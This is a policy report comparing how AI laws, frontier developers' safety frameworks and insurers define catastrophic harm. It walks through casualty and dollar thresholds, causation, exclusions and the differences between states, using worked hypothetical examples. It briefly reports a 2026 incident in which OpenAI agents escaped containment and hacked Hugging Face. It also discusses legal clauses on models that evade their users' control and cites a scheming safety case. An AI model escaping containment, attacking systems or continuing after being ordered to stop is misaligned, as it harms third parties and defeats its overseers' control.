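# How AI laws, AI companies and insurers define catastrophic harm

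## What is in a definition of catastrophic harm, and what does it decide?

A definition of catastrophic harm separates a technology's most serious outcomes from its ordinary accidents, so that particular duties, precautions or payments follow. In artificial intelligence, legislators write such definitions into laws on the most advanced models, the companies that build those models into their safety policies, and insurers, who may have to pay when a model causes damage, into their contracts.

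The laws and the company policies deal mostly with frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at the leading edge. Lawmakers need a way to identify such a model before anyone knows what it can do, and those in the United States have settled on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. California's threshold is more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning, according to the law's text in AGORA's archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53*, 2025). SB 53 encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their models below that threshold, but doesn't require it, even if many people are killed.

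A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it assesses and limits the most serious risks of its models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research organisation METR, identifies twelve of them.

Insurance is a contract in which a policyholder pays a premium and the insurer pays for covered losses, usually up to a limit. Reinsurance is insurance that insurers buy for themselves. An exclusion is a clause that removes a kind of loss from a policy, and exclusions can largely determine what a policy covers. For example, the *Glossary of Insurance Terms* from the NAIC, the association of US insurance regulators, defines an "all-risk" policy as one that covers whatever its wording does not explicitly exclude.

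### The parts, tried on one example

Suppose four people with undergraduate training in chemistry ask a frontier model for help making a toxic gas. The model gives them expert-level guidance, and they release the gas in a city railway station. Twenty-one people die and 45 suffer serious injuries. Replacing contaminated trains and equipment costs $450 million, and nearby businesses lose $700 million in trade while the district is closed.

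California's "catastrophic risk" is, in short, a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. Harm like that at the station fits this definition because a chemical weapon was used and there were 66 victims in one incident.

Start with what the drafter chose to measure. If only deaths count, the total falls from 66 to 21 and the answer becomes no. People who paraphrase these definitions slip on this point quite easily. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document in which the company explains how it complies with the California law, refers to "greater than 50 fatalities" and leaves out the injured. That probably changes nothing legally, since the same document adopts the statute's own definition, but a reader who relied on the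 paraphrase would get the station attack wrong. Money behaves in the same way. Property damage of $450 million is well short of a billion, while a definition that counted all economic damage would reach $1.15 billion and pass. (Some of the lost trade might arguably count in California too, because SB 53 includes intangible property.)

A drafter can also measure what a model is able to do instead of counting victims. OpenAI places a model in the second of its three tiers for chemical and biological risk if the model can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The model in the example would have reached that tier in the company's own tests months before the attack, and would still belong there if the police had arrested all four people on their way to the station.

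Definitions also differ in how much harm they require. The station attack would not count if California's threshold of 50 people were doubled, and it falls far short of the thousands of deaths or grave injuries in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks. Some documents set no threshold. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in its safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The outside reviewers built a definition from New York's law and a British government scale: more than one billion in economic impact (treating pounds and dollars as roughly equal), more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. The station attack would meet that definition because of its economic impact, although it harmed too few people to meet the other thresholds.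 Under California's law, it harmed enough people to qualify, but it would not meet the financial threshold unless lost trade counts.

Whether a law counts harm per incident or in total matters as much as the threshold it sets. If the group struck three stations over three weeks, with 22 victims at each, the total would still be 66. Under a single-incident rule, however, the attacks would qualify only if the three releases counted as one incident, and SB 53 does not separately define "incident". The rule also excludes large totals made up of small, separate losses. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use an estimate of about $500 billion a year for global cybercrime damage, but warn that it does not match SB 53's measure, partly because the law counts property damage from one incident, not an annual total. Two million separate frauds of $1,000 each would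 total $2 billion without meeting SB 53's definition.

In insurance, the same choice determines who pays. A reinsurer might agree to cover an insurer's losses above $200 million per event. It would owe $250 million if the three releases counted as one event costing $450 million, but nothing if they counted as three events costing $150 million each.

Definitions also differ in the causal link they require between the model and the harm. Suppose one of the four in the single-station example is a trained chemist who asks the model only why a batch keeps spoiling. A court might go either way on whether the model did "materially contribute" to the deaths. New York's test was originally stricter. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* points out that the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, and the developer's actions a "substantial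 factor" in it, until amendments brought the wording into line with California's. The chemist's case would have been much less likely to meet that test. Companies often assess causation by comparing the model's help with a baseline instead. OpenAI's baseline for novices is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, so guidance that a 2021 search engine would have supplied just as well counts as no added help.

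Most definitions of this sort also list the causes that qualify. SB 53 lists three: (1) expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; (2) a cyberattack by a model, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human supervision; and (3) a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. If there were no attackers, and a model running a chemical plant's controls misread a sensor and opened the wrong valve, the gas could harm the same 66 people. Yet this malfunction seems to fit none of the three causes, because nobody made a weapon, there was no criminal intent, and the model did not evade anyone's control.

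Exclusions remove cases that would otherwise qualify. If everything the model told the attackers was already in a library textbook in much the same form, California's exclusion for publicly accessible information applies and the case no longer qualifies. An insurer's exclusion can be broader. An all-risk policy on the station might cover the $450 million, but if a clause excluded all losses from chemical weapons, the insurer would pay nothing, however large the loss.

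### A risk or an event

SB 53 uses "catastrophic risk" for harm that may still happen and "critical safety incident" for things that have already occurred, including harm resulting from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The developer in the example could therefore face a catastrophic risk on the day its testers found that the model could coach novices through the synthesis, before anyone was hurt. The critical safety incident was the later attack at the station.

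Investigators can count victims after an event, but someone has to judge how likely a future harm is, and drafters tend to be vague about how likely it must be. California's definition refers to a "foreseeable and material" risk and gives no percentage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly criticises OpenAI for stating how bad "severe harm" must be without giving a quantitative probability for any specific risk.

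Anterola and colleagues try to bring probability in. For each route to harm they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm from each success:

expected harm = attempts × probability of success × harm per success

They then subtract the harm expected without AI. Suppose that five groups a year try an attack like the one at the station, that one attempt in ten succeeds without AI, and that each success harms 66 people. Expected harm without AI is 5 × 0.1 × 66, or 33 victims a year. If the model doubles the success rate, expected harm rises to 66 victims a year, and AI accounts for the extra 33.

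That extra 33 is an annual average, and it is below California's single-incident threshold of 50 even though every successful attack is above it. A legislator who swapped one measurement for the other would therefore change which models were covered. The average is also hard to estimate. Anterola and colleagues give illustrative figures for cyberattacks but conclude that the evidence on biological weapons is too thin to support a number.

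### What the label switches on

In law, the definition of catastrophic harm triggers publication and reporting duties. A large frontier developer in California, with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to Gluck, the law also protects certain employees who disclose a substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists January 2027 as the effective date of New York's version, which sets a 72-hour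 deadline for reporting most incidents.

None of these duties is a ban. A developer that published its framework, followed it and reported on time would have met them even after 21 deaths. California's penalties, up to $1 million per violation, are for failing to publish the framework, follow it or report. Whether the victims could sue is a separate question.

A company's own policy can go further and affect whether a model is released at all. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards reduce that risk. Of the twelve policies METR compared, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development.

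But the company can rewrite these promises. Before the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's policy included a commitment to pause, as Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states that the company cannot commit to the industry recommendations on its own. For models that can significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical weapons, the company's own plan is to maintain or improve its filters on dangerous requests, access controls and security. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) notes that it remains free to pause development even where the policy does not require it.

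If an insurance policy excludes catastrophes, the insurer can refuse to pay for one, but in a reinsurance contract a catastrophe may be the condition for payment. The NAIC defines a catastrophe bond as one that loses value when an insurer's disaster losses pass a certain size, because the bond's funds go towards those losses. The station's insurer might therefore argue to its policyholder that the attack falls under an exclusion, and to its reinsurer that it was one large covered event.

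### Why one line will not serve all three

Regulators want notice of serious risks, and the opening findings of SB 53 describe a need to alert policymakers and the public to them without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. For that purpose, a threshold should be low enough to give warning and clear enough for a developer to know when to report. California also requires a yearly review of whether its definitions of frontier models and developers are still right, and reviewers must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. The review does not cover the harm thresholds of 50 victims or $1 billion.

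A company has to judge a model before releasing it, when there are no casualties to count. Its staff can test what the model does, so a threshold based on capabilities is easier to apply than one based on deaths. These tests still leave doubt, and OpenAI reports that it has treated models as over a threshold because it could not rule out that they had crossed it. Anterola and colleagues complain that companies often rely on internal tests, which makes it difficult for outsiders to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold.

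Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for things like existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and deals with California's statutory definition in separate documents. The station attack would not be a catastrophe in that plain sense. A model able to help only with attacks of that size might not even reach the company's chemical-weapons threshold, which refers to weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages".

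The largest possible loss has to be manageable within the insurer's capacity, according to *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a study for an association of insurance companies. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) also lists independence among the conditions for an insurable risk, meaning that losses should not all arrive together. The station attack may meet both conditions. With a policy limit of $300 million, the insurer pays no more than that toward the $450 million of damage.

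A fault in a widely used model is more worrying. If it costs 10,000 policyholders $100,000 each, insurers owe $1 billion, even though no single claim looks catastrophic. Insurers call this systemic risk, a term EU AI law uses for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Jia and colleagues expect insurers to respond with low coverage limits. Trout, who wrote *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) while working at an AI insurance company, observes that policies typically exclude catastrophic risks. Trout argues that a specialised insurer covering the major developers for these risks is unlikely to appear unless government requires the cover.

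## What counts as a catastrophic risk under the laws of California, New York and Illinois?

Three US states have enacted laws on frontier models, and all three use the same definition of catastrophic risk. Governor Gavin Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) in September 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed one version of the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026), signed its replacement on March 27, 2026. Illinois enacted SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026.

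The three laws define catastrophic risk in nearly the same words, so a developer can run one assessment for all three. They differ mainly in whom they cover, what they require and when they take effect.

### Likelihood and causation

The definition begins with a "foreseeable and material risk". These two adjectives exclude disasters that nobody has reason to expect, but none of the laws defines either word. "Material" presumably refers to likelihood, since later clauses set how large the harm must be. If a developer's testers estimated a one in 10,000 chance each year that a model would help someone kill a thousand people, companies could reasonably disagree about whether that risk was material.

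Foreseeability leaves developers less discretion, because lawyers normally test it by what a reasonable person would have anticipated. A company can't stop a risk from counting as foreseeable by choosing not to look for it. One argument for the vague wording is that a percentage threshold would be hard for anyone to apply honestly while estimates are as poor as Anterola and colleagues found them to be for biological weapons.

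The risk must come from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, which covers more than public release. "Storage" includes keeping a trained model that someone might steal, and "use" includes a company using a model in its own research before customers have access.

The developer's activity must also "materially contribute" to the harm. If it had to be the only cause, the definition would cover hardly any weapons cases, because these usually also involve a human attacker. The word "materially" excludes trivial help, such as translating an invoice for someone buying laboratory glassware. Companies must judge for themselves what counts as material between trivial help and sole causation. Only New York's law expressly preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible. Any defendant could probably argue that anyway,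 so the provision may do little more than reassure developers.

### More than 50 people

Deaths and serious injuries count together toward the threshold of more than 50 people, so one death and 50 serious injuries would pass it, but 50 deaths with no serious injuries would not.

Any casualty threshold would look arbitrary, but the exact number matters less than it seems because the definition covers the risk of harm rather than the number of people actually harmed. A model that could help someone kill 40 people with a nerve agent could usually help the same person kill 60 in a more crowded room, so few dangerous capabilities will fall clearly below the threshold.

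None of the laws defines "serious injury". Elsewhere they use "bodily injury" and "serious physical injury", so a lawyer could argue that legislators meant something wider here, perhaps including severe psychological harm. That argument is weak, because nothing in the legislative findings suggests that legislators had mental injury in mind.

### A billion dollars of property

The financial threshold is more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property", and all three laws define property as "tangible or intangible". They include intangible property because a cyberattack can ruin a company without damaging anything physical. Stolen cryptocurrency and wiped databases can therefore count.

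Whether lost business counts is less clear, because none of the definitions mentions business interruption, the income a firm loses while it cannot operate. The better reading is that pure business interruption does not count, because a shop that loses a week's sales still owns everything it owned before. Drafters who want to include economic damage in general can say so, as OpenAI did in its policy.

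Lost income could arguably count, because SB 53 requires courts to construe it liberally and contract rights are a form of intangible property. The drafters also excluded one financial loss by name, the loss of value of equity, so a lawyer might infer that they meant to include others. But shares are themselves property, so the exclusion has a purpose even if lost income doesn't count.

Suppose a model acting without supervision attacks a payments company. It steals $700 million from customers' accounts and destroys records that cost $200 million to rebuild. Merchants lose $2 billion in sales while the system is down, and the company's shares lose $6 billion in value. The losses total $8.9 billion, but on the narrow reading only $900 million of that is property loss, so the attack falls below the threshold. If the merchants' lost sales also count, the total is $2.9 billion and the attack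 qualifies.

Lost sales are easy to exaggerate, and many of them simply move to another day or another shop. This is a fair argument for the narrow reading when an outage is brief, but a weaker one when a cyberattack does most of its harm through disruption. A legislature could settle the question by adding one sentence to the law.

The equity exclusion is easier to justify, because without it even a fairly small hack could cause a billion dollars in losses if news of it lowered one company's share price. California and New York put the exclusion in its own section, while Illinois put it among the penalties. It covers only equity, so a fall in the value of bonds or cryptocurrency might still count if a model caused it through listed conduct.

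### A single incident

The harm must arise from a "single incident", but none of the three laws defines "incident". The phrase "arising from" probably covers harm that takes time to appear. If someone releases a pathogen once and people die over the next six months, the deaths still arise from one release. The same reasoning should apply to a computer worm that spreads from one machine.

Because these laws leave out accumulated harm, a developer could know that its model contributes to enormous total losses and have no duty under them to assess those losses. The exclusion could be defended on the grounds that the laws are about emergencies, and that regulators and courts can address other harm with tools such as fraud and product liability law. SB 53 leaves existing rights and remedies in place.

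### The conduct that qualifies

Large harm is not enough without one of three kinds of conduct by the model.

**Help with weapons.** The model provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Gluck calls this a relatively high standard. The phrase could mean help as good as an expert would give a beginner, or help that even an expert would find useful. The first reading fits the wording better, because "expert-level" describes the assistance, not the person receiving it. Under that reading, a model that gave a beginner this help would qualify even if everything it taught was already known to science.

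The list omits conventional explosives, and "creation or release" does not obviously cover advice on choosing a target or getting a finished weapon past security. The drafters could reply that bomb-making instructions circulated long before chatbots, and that a longer list would cover almost any model that can answer some chemistry questions.

**Unsupervised attacks and crimes.** Acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

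This leaves a large gap for hacking under human direction. A criminal could pick a hospital network, check the model's progress every hour and approve each step, while the model does all the technical work. That is arguably meaningful supervision, and if so, this clause does not cover the attack, however much damage it does. The laws don't specify whose oversight matters. A court could decide that only someone trying to prevent harm provides "meaningful" oversight, but that would read a lot into one word.

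SB 53's findings mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" as a source of catastrophic risk, so it is odd that its definition covers hacking only when a model acts without human supervision. One defence of this limit is that prosecutors can already charge a person who directs a hack, whereas it may be unclear whom to charge when a model acts alone. But the laws cover a model's help with releasing nerve gas, even though prosecutors can also charge the person who releases it. The legislators may have thought that help with weapons was a more distinctive danger.

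The list of crimes is also short, omitting arson, sabotage and manslaughter. The phrase about conduct by a human avoids the objection that a machine can't commit a crime. But murder normally requires a particular state of mind, and the phrase doesn't specify what state of mind a court should attribute to the machine.

The model **evades the control** of "its frontier developer or user". This part of the definition doesn't require a crime or deception. Because evading a user's control is enough, it could apply to an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) that keeps working after a customer orders it to stop.

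It's less clear how to distinguish evasion from ordinary failure. A model that misunderstands an instruction has not clearly evaded anyone. California's findings describe risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", words that New York's findings omit, so a lawyer in California has slightly more support for reading evasion broadly. The short wording has an advantage because nobody knows exactly what a serious loss of control would look like, and a detailed description might exclude the one that happens.

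### What the laws leave out

The definition has three exclusions besides the equity rule. The California State Assembly's (2025) analysis of the final bill lists the exclusions for public information, equity and federal activity among changes made to address opponents' concerns.

The laws exclude risks from information that the public could get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, their term for a general-purpose model trained on broad data. The exclusion therefore covers a model that repeats a textbook, but a developer can't rely on it by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer.

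The scope of the exclusion depends largely on the meaning of "substantially similar form". Suppose a model collects steps from 40 scientific papers, corrects two errors and arranges the result as a protocol for a beginner. The stronger view is that the exclusion would not apply, because the user could not have found the assembled protocol elsewhere, though a developer could argue that it applies because each fact is public. The exclusion also covers only information, so it would not help a developer whose model carried out a cyberattack using well-known techniques.

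Lawful activity of the federal government does not count as a catastrophic risk under these laws, which keeps the states out of military and intelligence work. State and foreign governments get no such exclusion. California's SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. Some of the most dangerous uses of AI may be federal, and state laws of this kind will not expose them. Defenders of the exclusion can answer that a state has little power to supervise national defence anyway.

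**Other software.** The definition excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". This seems redundant, since the main definition already requires a material contribution. But it may usefully imply that harm through other software counts when the model's contribution is material. The fact that a customer connected the model to a hacking tool does not by itself exclude the harm.

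### Which developers have duties

All three states use California's thresholds of 10^26 training operations for a frontier developer and $500 million in yearly revenue for a "large" one. A company meets the first threshold as soon as it starts training such a model, and its affiliates' revenue counts toward the second. California's legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million as they narrowed the bill.

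Revenue is an imperfect guide to a company's resources. A new laboratory with $5 billion of investors' money, no product and no wealthy affiliate could train an enormous model without counting as a large developer. It would still have to publish a basic transparency report when it released the model, report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. But in all three states, only large developers face civil penalties for breaking these rules.

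The compute threshold excludes capable models that took less computation to train. In SB 53's findings, the California legislature acknowledges that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be necessary. One argument for the threshold is that developers can count operations before a model is finished.

There are some smaller differences in coverage:

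- New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. SB 53 has no such limit.
- New York exempts accredited universities in the state for academic research, along with Empire AI, a research consortium.
- New York and Illinois define a "person" who can be a developer in a way that leaves out government bodies. SB 53 does not define the word.
- In Illinois, giving outsiders access to a model mainly for research does not count as deployment. The other two laws exempt access for development and evaluation but don't mention research, so they might require a transparency report in a case where Illinois would not.

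### What the definition governs

The laws list ten topics that a large developer's published framework must cover, including the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside assessors, and the security of its unreleased models. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. California and Illinois require the company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. Gluck thinks this wording may mean that New York expects slightly more practical detail.

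A large developer's transparency report for a new model must summarise its risk assessment results and the involvement of outside evaluators. The developer must also send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In New York and Illinois, the developer needs the state's agreement to use another schedule, while in California it only has to specify the schedule in writing.

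The definition also limits which false statements the rule on honesty covers. No frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that misled the public about its chatbot's effect on teenagers' mental health would probably not break this rule, though it might break others.

California bars cities and counties from adopting their own rules specifically on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so a narrow definition leaves them freer to regulate other risks. The state's whistleblower provisions define catastrophic risk in terms of foundation models instead of frontier models, so a safety employee at a frontier developer can report a catastrophic danger from one of its smaller models, even though the developer's published framework need not cover that model. These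 protections cover only employees whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees rely on California's general whistleblower law.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Framework duty begins | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Independent audits | None | None | Yearly, from January 1, 2028 |
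| Disclosure statement naming owners and contacts | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower rules in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The start dates for California come from the law firm Kilpatrick (2025), and New York's come from the state legislature's online code. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the Illinois timetable. From 2027 a large developer must summarise the risk assessments it made under its framework, but Illinois does not require it to have a framework until 2028. The largest companies already have one because of California's law.

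Of the three states, only Illinois requires developers to undergo an audit (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor unredacted documents and publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the findings. The auditor judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and transparency requirements, and assesses its internal controls. A developer that had described and followed its procedures could therefore pass even if its models remained very dangerous.

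The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a large developer, and a $3 million penalty is 0.6%. Only the state attorneys general can seek these penalties. New York and Illinois also rule out private lawsuits based on violations of their acts, although all three states leave other legal duties in place.

### Who judges the risk, and enforcement so far

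Developers assess catastrophic risk themselves, choosing the tests, setting the thresholds and deciding whether a danger is foreseeable and material. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53, the bill prescribed no particular standards and only required developers to explain whether and how they assess these risks. The final law works the same way. Gluck finds that neither California nor New York explicitly requires a specific test. The laws also set no maximum level of risk, so a company can comply by following a weak framework.

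*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote, defends this approach. It argues that the state should first make companies disclose evidence and then check their claims, because companies hold much of the technical expertise and early rules could entrench bad policy. The report also treats some basic questions as open, including how detailed frameworks should be and which companies the law should cover.

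Critics doubt that much checking will happen. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicts that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services receives regular risk summaries, but no agency gains the power to test a model.

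In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. This looks a lot like the unsupervised cyberattack and evasion of control described in SB 53's definition. But the state concluded that the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Pho that Newsom should have accepted an earlier and broader bill. In August, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* that OpenAI had asked the state to strengthen SB 53.

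*OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI. He sued the company in November. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he alleges the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. SB 53's definition also uses the word "foreseeable", but a ruling on whether the attack was foreseeable would help interpret that definition only if the court were applying SB 53 or borrowed the same test.

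Newsom has responded by seeking stronger rules. In September he ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years before, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the resulting recommendations, which would end much of the reliance on companies' own judgment. The state would set baseline standards, require independent testing during training and after release, and expand incident reporting. It could also order a model to be shut down in an emergency.

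These are proposals, and the self-assessment system remains in force as of December 2026. By January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must complete its first yearly review of who is covered. From that date, the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general must publish anonymised reports on the incidents and whistleblower complaints they have reviewed.

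## Where did the numbers come from, and what have other bills proposed?

Senator Scott Wiener carried California's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It targeted "critical harm", which it defined mainly as "mass casualties" or at least $500 million in damage. The bill did not say how many victims counted as mass casualties. Developers could have read the phrase as anything from a dozen deaths to a thousand, and a court would have had to settle its meaning after the harm occurred.

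Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting to "a solution that is not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes his objection in *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for a July hearing. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out their recommendations.

### From "mass casualties" to 50 people

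The July 2025 version of SB 53 set the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act a month earlier with almost the same figures, 100 or more people and at least $1 billion. By September, SB 53's casualty threshold had fallen to 50, but its damage threshold was still $1 billion.

The summaries that open the committee's two analyses give no reason for either number. The committee's September analysis lists more than a dozen ways in which the bill had become narrower to meet opponents' concerns. The halving is not on the list, which makes sense, because a lower number makes the bill broader. (Both summaries also describe the line as a number of deaths and forget the injured, the same slip that OpenAI made.)

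It may have been part of a trade. Several other phrases in the definition changed between July and September, and most of those changes went the other way:

- The July text counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Three gas attacks by one group, with 40 victims each, would have counted together as 120. The final law keeps only "single incident".
- The July text covered a model that could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack. The final law covers a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight.
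- The July text covered any "serious or violent felony" committed with limited human intervention, a category that in California includes arson and voluntary manslaughter. The final law names murder, assault, extortion and theft.

At least one of these gaps, hacking under human direction, was probably deliberate. Legislators removed draft wording that covered it, and the committee describes "narrowing and refining various definitions" as one of the concessions.

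New York then replaced its own figure with California's, Illinois used it too, and both federal proposals of 2026 repeat it. Four of the five texts seem to have copied the first, so their agreement is weak evidence that 50 is the right threshold. The better argument for using the same figure is that one assessment can then serve every state.

| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Money | Main consequence |
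|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | "Mass casualties", undefined | $500 million | Ban on release at unreasonable risk |
| RAISE Act as first passed (June 2025) | 100 or more | $1 billion | Ban on deployment at unreasonable risk |
| SB 53 (July 2025 draft) | More than 100 | Over $1 billion | Publication and incident reports |
| SB 53 as enacted (September 2025) | More than 50 | Over $1 billion | Publication and incident reports |
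| Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | More than 50 | Over $1 billion | Licensed outside assessment |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 bill) | More than 50 | Over $1 billion | Licensed outside assessment, emergency suspension |

### What the line used to control

SB 1047 would have based much more regulation on its definition than SB 53 does. Developers would have had to write safety protocols before training began, build in a way to shut the model down, and put reasonable safeguards in place, subject to outside auditing, before release. The bill would also have prohibited releasing or using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a state agency, the Board of Frontier Models, to oversee these rules.

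The RAISE Act as first passed kept the most important provision, which barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The March 2026 replacement dropped both this ban and the old definition.

Under current laws, a company can conclude that its model might well help someone kill hundreds of people, publish a summary of that conclusion, and release the model anyway. A ban would make that illegal, but the word "unreasonable" would be hard to apply. Nobody can say with much confidence whether a model's chance of contributing to a nerve gas attack is one in 1,000 a year or one in 100,000, and a court judging the release afterwards would know that the attack had happened. Cautious companies might hold back useful models, while others would probably find an expert to call the risk reasonable.

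SB 53 never banned risky releases, but the July draft would have held companies more accountable for them than the September text does. If deploying a model would pose a catastrophic risk, the developer would have had to publish its reasons for deploying it. Companies would also have had to publish their assessments of models used internally, and the committee added yearly outside audits from 2030. The September text doesn't require audits or published reasons, and companies send summaries of their internal assessments to the state confidentially. The same round of amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

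Seen this way, the drop from 100 people to 50 made little difference to developers, because a lower number only adds a few pages to a document they already publish. They would fight over every word of the definition if crossing the line made a release illegal. Anthropic supported the September version, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed it.

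### The definition goes to Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The release came shortly after Illinois legislators passed their own bill and the White House issued an executive order on AI security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Obernolte followed it on July 23 with a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). That bill had five original cosponsors, including Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

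Both texts look like copies of California's definition, and both differ from it in ways that would change results.

The June draft leaves out the phrase "single incident". It requires only that more than 50 people be harmed, or more than $1 billion in property be lost or damaged, "as a result of" a frontier model doing one of the listed things. Two million thefts of $1,000 each, carried out by a model acting alone, could therefore count. The draft also doesn't exclude falls in share value. In the earlier example of the attack on a payments company, California's law, read narrowly, would count only the $900 million of property loss. Under the June draft, the $6 billion fall in the value of the company's shares might count as well, in which case almost any serious hack of a big listed company would be a catastrophe. The draft may be stricter than California's law on causation, because "as a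 result of" could require harm that would not have happened without the model, while California's material contribution test can be met by one cause among several.

The FRONTIER Act restores "materially contribute", "single incident" and the exclusion for shares. It also adds "cyber weapon" to the list of weapons without defining it. Like the June draft, it replaces California's "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available".

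Adding cyber weapons partly closes the gap that California created in 2025. The clause would apply when a criminal closely supervises a model as it writes new malware for an attack on hospitals, if malware counts as a cyber weapon. It might still not apply if the criminal has the model break in with stolen passwords and ordinary administrative tools.

The new wording on assistance is harder to judge. Help no longer has to be expert-level, so a model that gives a beginner modest but unpublished advice could qualify as a catastrophic risk. But if a rival's chatbot already gives the same advice to anyone who asks, a developer could argue that the assistance is publicly available and that its own model is no longer a catastrophic risk. The bill's separate exclusion for public information prevents this argument by not counting information that comes only from another foundation model, but the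 weapons clause has no such limit. A court would probably read the two together. If it didn't, once one company had released a dangerous model, other models that gave the same help would no longer count as catastrophic risks under that clause.

The bill also changes which duties apply to which developers. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. This definition would cover some heavily funded laboratories that California's test of $500 million in yearly revenue excludes, but a laboratory with no sales would still be exempt. A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. Officials could raise these figures and the compute threshold by regulation, but not lower them. They could not change the catastrophic harm thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

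### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

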